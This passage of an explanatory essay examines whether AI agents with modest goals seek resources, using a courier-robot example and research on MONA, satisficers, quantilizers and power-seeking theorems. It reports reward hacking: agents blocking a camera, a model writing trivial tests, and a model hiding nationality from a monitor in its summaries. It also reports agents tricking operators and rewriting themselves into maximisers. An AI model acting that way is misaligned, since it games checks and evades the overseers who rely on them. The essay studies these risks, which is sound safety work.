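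The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all the rewards are final. Money or influence outside the room is therefore no use to the agent. Cohen and colleagues present the design as an exception to instrumental convergence. Similarly, a courier would have no use for the store room if it could get there only after its score was final.

Cohen and colleagues also identify a weakness. The agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and it might conclude that they come from a memory cell in the computer. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. To make the agent favour the correct theory, they penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict events during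 an episode. They assume that treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens takes less memory than tracking how it changes.

Given that assumption, they prove that with a harsh enough penalty the agent will probably end up with no reason to influence the outside world. But they prove only that this happens eventually, and the algorithm would need far too much computation to run. Inside the room, the agent still gains by giving answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

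Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) shortens the horizon in a way developers can use on real models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of an episode also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it. MONA reinforces each action only for its immediate reward and an approval score, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be later. Driving to the store room earns the courier robot nothing immediately, so under MONA the robot would learn to make that detour only if the overseer approved.

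Using the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate results of its current action but not any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control everything up to the end of the episode. Their paper is about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want, but the theorem applies equally to acquiring a battery that would increase the agent's reward several steps later.

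The experiment most like the courier's delivery uses a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box, loses 0.01 per step, and has at most 50 steps. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The step penalty didn't prevent this because it could total at most 0.5, while the second box earned 1. Blocking the camera also kept the episode from ending after the first box, so making a task short does little to limit an agent that can control when the task ends.

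With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When the researchers changed the setup so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent started blocking it only at longer horizons. A safe horizon therefore has to be shorter than the shortest harmful plan. Developers won't usually know how long that is, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

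The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

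In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor checking for mentions of nationality rarely detected. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

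The approval has to be based on a prediction of what an action will lead to, because approval based on actual results brings back the long horizon. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the actual loan decisions of a second, fixed model, the trained model learned to pass applicants' nationality to that model.

MONA also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues say it will earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", because an agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a mistake. They didn't recommend MONA for early-2025 systems, for which they considered monitoring a better first step. The loss should be smaller for a modest goal such as delivering a parcel, since an overseer can usually foresee a good way to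 do it.

A one-step horizon also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. If a software agent can get administrator access with a single request, and that request immediately raises its score, MONA leaves the incentive in place. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps small enough for people to evaluate. They add that a model may still carry out multi-step schemes for reasons unrelated to this stage of its training.

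### Longer tasks

A short horizon suits a short job, but some modest goals take a long time to reach. Suppose a coding job would take a skilled programmer several days. While agents fail at it half the time, a resource could add up to 0.5 to their chance of success, so the goal isn't modest. Once they succeed 99% of the time, a resource can add at most 0.01, which makes the goal modest. But the job is just as long, and agents may still have thousands of opportunities to acquire a resource while doing it.

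Carlsmith considers training on episodes as long as a month. Such training still gives the model no direct reason to care about anything after the month ends, so the main argument against beyond-episode goals is as strong as it is for five-minute episodes. Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make these goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about distant consequences. Even a model that cares only about its reward within the month has time for fairly ambitious plans, including helping to take control of the reward process if that would increase its reward before the month ends.

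For still longer tasks, waiting for the result is impractical. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't run many year-long episodes, but it can reward the agent now for actions that seem likely to raise profit later. This is somewhat like MONA's approval score, except that the company wants the agent to adopt the long-term goal as its own. If the training succeeded, the company would have deliberately given the agent a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith adds that predictions are a less precise guide than results. A supervisor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. The supervisor could then reward a different long-term goal from the one intended. Developers of an agent for modest jobs can often avoid this problem, because most such jobs finish soon enough for them to score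 the actual result.

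## What the agent does once a plan is good enough

The courier robot in the earlier sections looks for the best plan that its deadline and costs allow. Its developers could instead give it a success threshold and let it stop looking once a plan reaches it. If the threshold is 90%, the direct route is good enough because it succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot gains nothing from the four extra percentage points that the battery would add.

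People call several designs modest, but these designs treat the battery differently. A capped maximiser gets no reward for delivering a second parcel but still picks the plan most likely to deliver the first. A satisficer accepts any plan whose chance of success reaches the threshold. A frugal satisficer picks the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. The table shows what each would do if it had time for one attempt and could choose only between the direct route (95% chance of success) and the detour for the battery (99%).

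| Success threshold | Capped maximiser | Satisficer | Frugal satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Fetches the battery | Either plan | Goes straight to the desk |
| 97% | Fetches the battery | Fetches the battery | Fetches the battery |
| 99.5% | Fetches the battery | No acceptable plan | No acceptable plan |

At a 90% threshold, both plans are acceptable, so the threshold alone doesn't determine which one the satisficer chooses. The frugal satisficer goes straight to the desk because that takes fewer steps, and it does so however small the penalty per step. A capped maximiser with a step penalty stays out of the store room only if the penalty is at least 0.013 per step.

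At a threshold of 97%, only the detour is acceptable, so developers who raise the threshold to reduce lost parcels may be requiring the robot to collect resources. Adding steps to the detour won't stop a frugal satisficer, because it compares step counts only among acceptable plans. The robot will avoid the detour if it has a shorter acceptable plan, such as a wider corridor that takes 5 steps and succeeds 98% of the time.

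At 99.5%, what the robot does depends on what the developers wanted it to do when no plan is good enough. If it takes the best plan available, it behaves like the maximiser. If it keeps searching, it may find a plan that involves a battery and a master key. It is safest for the robot to stop and tell someone that it can't meet the target.

The frugal design removes the incentive for the detour as long as the threshold is no higher than p0, the success rate of the direct route. Developers should set the threshold somewhat below p0, because p0 can fall. If building work cuts the direct route's success rate to 88%, a robot with a 90% threshold will start fetching batteries. Developers also need to penalize more than steps. Attaching the spare battery on the dock takes no extra steps, so a robot penalized only for steps has no reason to leave it there.

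### Where satisficing comes from

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in 1956. According to *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023), Simon defined a satisficing agent as one that searches the available alternatives until it finds one whose return exceeds its aspiration level. Under this definition, what a robot does at a threshold of 90% depends on the order in which it searches. It will take the direct route if it considers that first, and fetch a battery if it considers the store room first.

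A satisficer can also judge an option without knowing what the best one is. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a learning algorithm that explores until it finds an action above its aspiration level, then keeps using it. The algorithm tracks "subjective regret", the running total of how far its rewards fall short of the aspiration. Ordinary regret compares the agent's rewards with those of the best possible action, which the agent can't observe. On the direct route, the courier's subjective regret falls by an average of 0.05 per delivery if it aspires to 90%, but rises by 0.02 per delivery if it aspires to 97%. With the higher aspiration, the courier has a reason to explore and might discover the store room.

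Satisficing can also prevent endless checking. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of an expected total of nine. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 90% of ten is nine, so it doesn't need to keep counting.

The agent needs only its current estimate to meet the threshold, which may matter later. Suppose the developers add a rule that the estimate must never fall below the threshold again. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong points out that the agent could then blind itself or turn itself off, because its estimate can't fall if no new information arrives. A courier with this rule might cover its camera after putting the parcel down.

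### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong argues that an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold, if it can modify itself, is to become a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser as with an otherwise identical satisficer. If the satisficer's own strategy would be complicated and rewriting itself would be simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their developers have very carefully ruled out every version of this self-modification.

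The complexity condition matters a great deal for modest goals. The courier's strategy is to drive four steps down a corridor, and rewriting its own decision procedure is unlikely to be easier than that. Several readers made the related objection that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might not. At 90%, however, both options satisfy the courier's threshold, so its choice again depends on how it breaks ties.

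Another reader asked why the agent would need to rewrite itself when it could simply make the same decisions as a maximiser. A commenter called BruceyB answered with an example of a game show. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 expected paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take a prize of 9 or turn it down and get 10. As a satisficer, she knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected total is 9, which meets the target.

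Sally could also avoid the problem by committing to a whole strategy in advance. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would behave like a maximiser in many situations anyway. But the example depends on Sally's target being equal to the most she can expect to win. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is and accept the 9. Like the courier at 97%, she has a threshold that is too high for the plan she would otherwise follow.

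Some of the disagreement is about where to put the cap. Armstrong's agent requires the expected number of paperclips to reach 9, so it would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 of them. One reader preferred an agent that maximises the expected value of min(paperclips, 9), so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worthless. This agent rejects the gamble, but Armstrong called it a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

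Capping the courier robot's reward doesn't remove its incentive to fetch a battery. The reward is always 0 or 1, so capping it at 0.9 makes the expected reward 0.9 × p, where p is the chance of success, and fetching a battery still raises p. Capping the probability at 0.9 removes the gain, because both routes succeed at least 90% of the time and min(p, 0.9) is therefore 0.9 for both. A developer who wants a satisficer must therefore cap the chance of success.

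A more practical worry is that the satisficer might hand the job to a maximiser. One commenter considered this the real problem, because building a helper that gathers resources is often a simple and effective way to meet a target, and the helper may keep gathering them after the target is met. A modest goal doesn't prevent this. Suppose the courier can send one message to a fleet-management program that maximises deliveries. Sending it takes 1 step instead of 4, so a frugal satisficer that counts only its own steps will do so, and the program may then empty the store room. As with a cap on energy, the developers have to count whatever other machines do on the robot's behalf.

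### Choosing at random among acceptable outcomes

A satisficer may also end up with resources without changing itself. In 2021 Turner extended the earlier theorems about optimal policies to an agent that chooses with equal probability among all the outcomes that reach its threshold.

Suppose a robot can end up with a cherry, an apple or a banana. If it goes one way it gets the cherry, and if it goes the other way it can get either the apple or the banana. The fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders. The table counts how many of these orders make the robot more likely to go each way.

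| Threshold | More likely to take the apple or banana | More likely to take the cherry | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At every threshold in the table, orders that favour the apple and banana outnumber those that favour the cherry by at least two to one. Averaged over all six orders, the robot takes an apple or banana two times in three. This is because the apple and banana make up two of the three outcomes, not because either fruit is useful for anything.

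The proof needs two properties. First, the names of the outcomes must not matter, so that if the cherry and the apple swap values, they also swap their chances of selection. Second, the robot must be at least as likely to choose something from a set as from any part of that set. If an order favours the cherry over the apple and banana together, swapping the values of the cherry and the apple makes the apple as likely as the cherry was. Including the banana can't lower that chance, so the new order favours the apple and banana. Swapping the cherry with the banana instead gives a second such order, so each order that favours the cherry has two counterparts that favour the apple and banana.

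*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this into a general theorem. It calls a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if developers can redirect it by changing its settings, such as its utility function. More exactly, every setting that favours A must have n rearrangements that favour B. These rearrangements must all be allowed, and no two may be the same, even if they start from different settings. Then, among settings that are rearrangements of one another, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

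The theorem covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, including maximising, satisficing and choosing completely at random, so changing the threshold doesn't avoid it. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" agent, which does avoid it because it chooses A whatever its settings. A courier whose developers have fixed its route to the desk is stubborn in this sense.

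A larger set of options establishes a tendency to choose from it only if it contains relabelled copies of the smaller set. Suppose the robot can have a cherry for certain or choose between two gambles. One gamble gives a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana, and the other reverses the odds. If two of the fruits are worth 1 and the third is worth nothing, a maximiser prefers the cherry in two of the three possible arrangements, even though there are two gambles and only one cherry. The courier's plans are also gambles, with a 95% or 99% chance of delivery, so counting them is not enough to establish a tendency.

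An agent also has to be capable enough to reach the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first room contains a key, and the player has to leave to get a sword. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will go for whichever object is worth more, so swapping their values changes whether it stays or leaves. An older algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not make it get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will therefore tend to seek power.

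The paper also lists cases in which its results don't apply or aren't worrying. The AI may share human interests, its decisions may not be retargetable, or they may be retargetable only over immediate actions and not over final outcomes. *Montezuma's Revenge* shows why that last distinction matters. The player starts with five possible actions, including going down a ladder. An agent that values the actions themselves will choose one of the other four under most settings of its preferences. But if going down were the only way to survive, an agent that values later outcomes would go down under most settings, because survival leads to more possible outcomes.

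Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not pursue its reward function at all, and that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. Turner has acknowledged that the theorems don't account for how people write reward functions in practice. For example, a developer who wants a parcel delivered is unlikely to write a random rearrangement of that goal.

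### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad makes two objections to the 2021 theorems about optimal policies, and both also apply to the satisficer version. In the first, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the earlier two-room example with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

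Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could solve the problem by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour, and shutdown might be no less attractive for being a single state. Thorstad finds the second response more plausible, and it seems unlikely that splitting one harmless state into a thousand would change what a sensible agent does.

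The other objection is that rearranging an agent's values is "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown, because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad considers whether the rearrangements might instead represent agents that developers could easily have built by mistake, and compares them to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most rearrangements criminal without making the person any more likely to commit a crime.

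Counting rearrangements gives the probability of a behaviour only if all the rearrangements are equally likely, and training makes some far more likely than others. The count may still be useful when developers know almost nothing about what an agent has learned to value.

### When both sides reach the goal

When goals are modest, often none of them favours acquiring resources, so a count over goals has nothing to compare. Suppose only the courier's delivery address varies, and it can reach every desk well enough with or without a battery from the store room. A frugal satisficer then goes straight to the desk for every address, so changing the address can't redirect the robot to the store room.

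The theorem's usual method of rearranging values also changes the kind of goal the agent has. The courier gives the same value to every outcome in which the parcel is on the desk, whether it ends up with no batteries or forty. Most rearrangements would give high values to scattered outcomes, such as a delivered parcel with three batteries and a lost parcel with seven. An agent with those values might well care about batteries, but it would no longer have the modest goal of delivering a parcel.

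Counting plans can still matter if the satisficer chooses among them at random. A robot might have one plan that takes a direct route and forty that go to the store room, one for each battery on the shelf. All forty-one pass a 90% threshold, so a satisficer that gives each an equal chance will fetch a battery about 98% of the time. If the developers treat the forty trips as one plan, that falls to 50%. In both cases the robot often fetches a battery despite having no incentive to. This is a small version of Dreamland, except that here the way the developers list the plans affects behaviour. Choosing the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources avoids the problem.

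### Quantilizers

If a random choice among all acceptable plans gives too much weight to strange ones, developers could make the agent choose mainly among ordinary ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

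Taylor proves that the expected cost of using a 10% quantilizer is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution, and for a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. This holds even for costs that nobody has included in the utility function. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, the quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does:

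Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives the bound.

Suppose the base distribution is a record of 1,000 deliveries by human porters, 20 of whom fetched a spare battery for their cart. Those 20 deliveries have the highest chance of success. A 10% quantilizer chooses at random from the top 100 deliveries, so it fetches a battery 20% of the time. A 1% quantilizer always fetches one. An agent that simply imitated the porters would fetch one 2% of the time, so the 10% quantilizer increases the behaviour tenfold, which is as much as the bound allows. Quantilizing weakens the incentive compared with maximising, but removes it only if the porters never fetched batteries.

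The design is better at preventing unusual behaviour. If seizing another robot's charger appears in one in 10,000 deliveries in the base distribution, a 10% quantilizer will do it in at most one in 1,000. MIRI suggests that the design could also avoid Armstrong's problem, which is that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer won't often build one if people rarely do. But this depends on the base distribution, because human programmers frequently hand work to other software, and a coding agent that learned from them might do the same.

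MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the bound because the factors from each step multiply. If the courier quantilizes each of four steps separately at 10%, a harmful sequence of four could become 10,000 times as likely as in the porters' records. Quantilizing whole deliveries keeps the factor at 10 for each delivery.

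Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on how the score is wrong. The guarantee is useful when the benefits missing from the score are limited, for example when the score leaves out only harms. If the score can miss large benefits, either imitation or maximising has the better guarantee. The courier's score probably meets the condition of missing only limited benefits, because it mainly leaves out the inconvenience to other people who need batteries.

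Even then, an easy goal leaves little for a quantilizer to improve. In the porter example, copying the porters delivers 95.1% of parcels and the 10% quantilizer delivers 95.8%. If the porters' behaviour caused an average unlisted harm of 0.001 per delivery, the quantilizer's could cause as much as 0.01. That possible increase of 0.009 is larger than the gain of about 0.007 in deliveries, so copying the porters may be better.

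Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a flawed score. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained to maximise the flawed scores exploited them in all three environments, and quantilizers did better on the true objectives.

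The 1% quantilizer did substantially better than imitation in the hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee. The experiments did not involve gathering resources, and they give only modest support for using quantilizers on a real courier.

### Aiming for a target

Dumas and Heitzig propose an agent that aims for a particular expected return, whereas a satisficer only sets a minimum. In their apple-harvesting example, a maximiser picks as many apples as it can, a satisficer picks at least a certain number, and an aspiring agent picks that number on average. Dumas and Heitzig also allow a range of acceptable averages. One of Armstrong's readers similarly suggested an agent that would fail if it expected either too few or too many paperclips. Such an agent has a reason not to become a maximiser,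 because a maximiser would overshoot.

A range works better than a single value for the courier. If the robot aims for exactly 90%, the direct route is too reliable, and it has to deliberately skip about one parcel in 19. If it aims for between 90% and 96%, it can always take the direct route, while always fetching a battery would put it above the range. But it could also fetch a battery on 96% of its trips and do nothing on the rest, which averages 95%. An upper limit on average success therefore rules out some plans that use resources but allows others that make less sense.

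Dumas and Heitzig tried to build such agents by modifying Q-learning. The results were promising in simple tasks with repeated choices among a few options, but fell short in small grid worlds. One version started with value estimates that were too low, so it overestimated how much it needed to do. It began each episode by taking the highest-value actions, overshot its target, and later learned to avoid reward near the end to bring its average down.

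That failure matters for any agent with a threshold. Dumas and Heitzig explain that an aspiring agent needs accurate values, whereas a maximiser only needs to know which action is best. If the courier has a 90% threshold and underestimates the direct route's success rate as 85%, it will go to the store room. With longer training, some of their agents' estimates improved enough for the method to work as well as a simpler alternative, though performance in an empty grid remained poor.

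*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm with a firmer guarantee when the agent has an accurate model of its environment. The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must be unable to return to a state it has left. The user specifies an acceptable range for the expected totals of several quantities, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. At every step, the algorithm picks a mixture of actions whose average results fall within the range, then calculates a new range for the state the agent reaches. If the original request is possible, the agent's expected totals will meet it.

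There are usually many ways to meet the request, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned, a measure they relate loosely to power-seeking. Another option is to stay close to a default policy learned from people. They also think it is useful for safety to choose at random among adequate actions, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This is reasonable for rare kinds of harm, but the example of the forty batteries shows why it works less well when many adequate plans involve taking something.

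The quantities can be probabilities of events, which is the most useful feature for the courier. Its developers could require at least a 90% chance of delivery and at most a 5% chance of taking a battery. The direct route meets both requirements, so the robot never needs a battery, although it may still take one on up to one trip in 20. If the developers instead require a 97% chance of delivery and keep the battery limit, these two plans can't meet both requirements, because the robot would have to fetch a battery on at least half its trips. The developers would learn this when they set the goal. However, as with a penalty on batteries, they have to know which resources to limit.

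## How much the agent would take

A courier robot that takes one of the forty batteries in the store room is much less of a problem than a robot that takes them all. The earlier comparisons show when the robot gains by fetching a first battery, but not when it should stop. That depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra battery falls and what the robot gives up to get each one.

### The best amount of a resource

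Let f be the probability that the agent fails with no extra resources, and R the number of units it acquires. Suppose each unit prevents the same share of the failures that remain, so that the probability of failure falls to f × e^(−kR). The constant k measures how effective the resource is. At k = 1, each unit prevents about 63% of the failures that the earlier units left. If success is worth 1 and each unit costs c, the expected score is

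1 − f × e^(−kR) − c × R.

At first, more of the resource reduces the chance of failure at a rate of kf per unit. If that is no more than c, the agent should take nothing. Otherwise it should keep going until the benefit of a little more, k × f × e^(−kR), has fallen to c. Solving for R gives the best amount:

R* = ln(kf / c) / k if kf is greater than c, and R* = 0 otherwise.

With k = 1 and c = 0.001, the agent would take about 3.9 units for a goal that fails 5% of the time and none for a goal that fails 0.1% of the time. If the units are whole batteries, a robot with the 5% goal takes four, because the fourth adds about 0.0016 to its chance of success, which is more than c, and a fifth would add only 0.0006.

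The table gives the best amount at other costs, still with k = 1.

| Cost per unit | Goal fails 50% of the time | Goal fails 5% of the time | Goal fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| One millionth | 13.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| One trillionth | 26.9 | 24.6 | 20.7 |

As the cost approaches zero, the best amount grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Once the agent takes any of the resource, cutting the cost to a tenth adds only 2.3 units. At a cost of exactly zero there is no best amount, because every additional unit helps a little.

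When the agent stops, its remaining probability of failure is c / k, regardless of f. With k = 1 and c = 0.001, it stops at a success rate of 99.9%. A maximiser that is penalised for the resources it takes therefore behaves much like a frugal satisficer with a 99.9% threshold, and a developer can lower that threshold by raising c.

The agent can have reason to take more of a resource when each unit is less effective. A robot might take a whole shelf of weak batteries but only a few from a shelf of good ones. With f = 0.05 and c = 0.001, the best amount is 3.9 units at k = 1 but about 16 units at k = 0.1. It peaks at f / (e × c), or about 18 units, when k is around 0.054, and drops to zero when k is 0.02 or less.

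The logarithm also depends on each unit preventing the same share of the remaining failures. Suppose instead that the probability of failure is f / (1 + R), which falls much more slowly as R grows. This could happen if the agent faces many rare problems, each needing more of the resource than the last. The best amount is then √(f / c) − 1. For the courier, that is about 6 units at a cost of 0.001 per unit, but more than 220,000 at a cost of one trillionth.

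For any shape, as with detours, the agent can't gain if the total cost exceeds f, so it should never take more than f / c units. At a cost of 0.001 per battery, the courier's limit is 50.

### Goals that more resources always help

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, it means raising the probability that the agent achieves the goal, and that probability is all that matters for the courier.

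A paperclip maximiser can also use resources to achieve more of its goal. In one of Gallow's thought experiments, an AI wants only paperclips and values each new one as much as the last. If a unit of metal adds v to its score and acquiring it subtracts c, the net gain is v − c for every unit. The AI takes all the metal it can get if v is greater than c, and none if v is smaller. When v is greater, doubling the supply doubles what the AI takes, whereas the courier would leave the extra batteries.

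Some AI safety researchers conclude that resource-seeking is dangerous mainly in agents with large-scale goals. They argue that money, technology and influence are useful mostly for carrying out large plans, so an agent with a small goal gains little from them. They add that, for resource-seeking to be dangerous, the agent must also keep pursuing these intermediate goals even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes.

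Two examples from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seem to contradict this. One is the paperclip maximiser, in this version an AI factory manager that converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. In the other, an AI told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem about prime numbers, turns the Solar System into computing hardware. Both jobs sound narrow, but the factory manager's goal is open-ended, so that example fits the researchers' claim.

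The Riemann goal is a better objection because it is bounded, since one correct answer completes it. But it isn't modest, because the AI is likely to fail with what it already has, and a little more computing power hardly helps. Suppose it fails 90% of the time, k is 0.001 and each unit costs 0.0001. The formula then gives about 2,200 units, compared with 6.2 for the courier at the same unit cost. How much an agent would take therefore depends less on how small its goal sounds than on how often it fails and how much each unit helps.

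Defenders of the large-scale view also reply that Bostrom's examples skip over what it means to give an AI a goal. Someone who wants a coffee doesn't usually order ten to make sure one arrives, because the goal is to get a coffee, not to maximise the probability of having one. This is a plausible description of people, and it might also fit some AI systems. The formula can't be used to determine whether it does, because the formula assumes a maximiser.

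### Predictions when the goal is unknown

Nobody can put numbers into the formula without knowing the agent's goal. To find out what we could still predict, Gallow models the agent's desires as a random draw that assigns a value to every way the world might turn out. The draw doesn't favour any outcome in advance, is symmetric around its average, and sets each outcome's value independently of the others. Gallow proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. So in a simple choice between taking a resource and leaving it, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

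A bias can appear when there are three or more actions. If the values follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less up to chance. The expected value of such an action varies more from one desire to another, so it is more often the best option and more often the worst. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. For the courier's direct route this is

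√(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.951.

The wider corridor succeeds 98% of the time and scores 0.980, while the trip for the battery scores 0.990. If each plan leads to its own two outcomes, the battery plan is best for 33.6% of random desires, the wider corridor for 33.4% and the direct route for 33.0%. This bias is tiny, and it doesn't favour success, because a plan that loses the parcel 99% of the time also scores 0.990.

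Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping the desires the agent already has and one towards choices that allow more choices later. An earlier draft of the paper illustrates the second with a game in which the agent can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and the agent commits to a plan in advance, nine of the ten possible plans start with waiting. But having more choices doesn't necessarily make an agent safer or richer. In another of the draft's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette. The courier already knows which prize it wants and can take it today.

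A reader of the draft objected that comparing two complete plans misses what people mean by instrumental convergence. The reader imagined a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can change through a million small edits. One action, improving technology, makes all later edits ten times as large. Either of any two plans may be equally likely to be better, but almost all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology. Gallow replied that the example involves two opposing biases. More plans follow an action that opens up choices, but their results are less predictable, and Gallow couldn't say which bias was stronger. The reader then fixed the number of available actions and made every result certain, which removes both biases.

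The reader's example is convincing for an agent that cares about all 1,000 numbers. A modest goal in the same world might be to raise one number by at least 0.05. If each small edit adds 0.01, the agent needs five edits and has a million steps to make them, so better technology doesn't help unless speed also counts.

Tarsney starts from similar ignorance but finds more support for convergence. Tarsney defines an agent as having more power at a point in a decision when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over the final outcomes. In the simplest case, one position offers everything another does and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first, because it can't do worse there and would do better under some goals. If the first position extends the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because whatever the agent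 wants, it can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

In a simple version of the courier's choice, the parcel either arrives or doesn't. Without a battery, the robot can make the chance of arrival anything from 0 to 95%, since it can always choose to do nothing. With one, the range is 0 to 99%. If the battery is free, an agent that wants the parcel to arrive will take it, and an agent that wants the opposite won't care. If both goals are equally likely and agents that don't care toss a coin, 75% of agents take the battery. This is a real tendency, but the calculation assumes the battery is free and doesn't cover whether agents would take a second.

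Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. The proof compares the ability to rule out any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, with the ability to make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows what each ability is worth when there are ten possible outcomes.

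| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent with a modest goal, such as a courier that has to deliver a parcel to a desk, will succeed in most circumstances. It therefore gains most from protection against the few in which it would fail. Someone monitoring the courier should watch for spares, backup copies and alternative routes more than for resources that would let it do something new.

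Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For nearly every goal, having that power is the best position to be in, or close to it. But the courier would accept at most a 5% risk of ruining the delivery to get it, whereas an agent with a 1% chance of reaching its goal would accept a risk of up to 99%. In a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what an agent will do.

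### What counts as a cost

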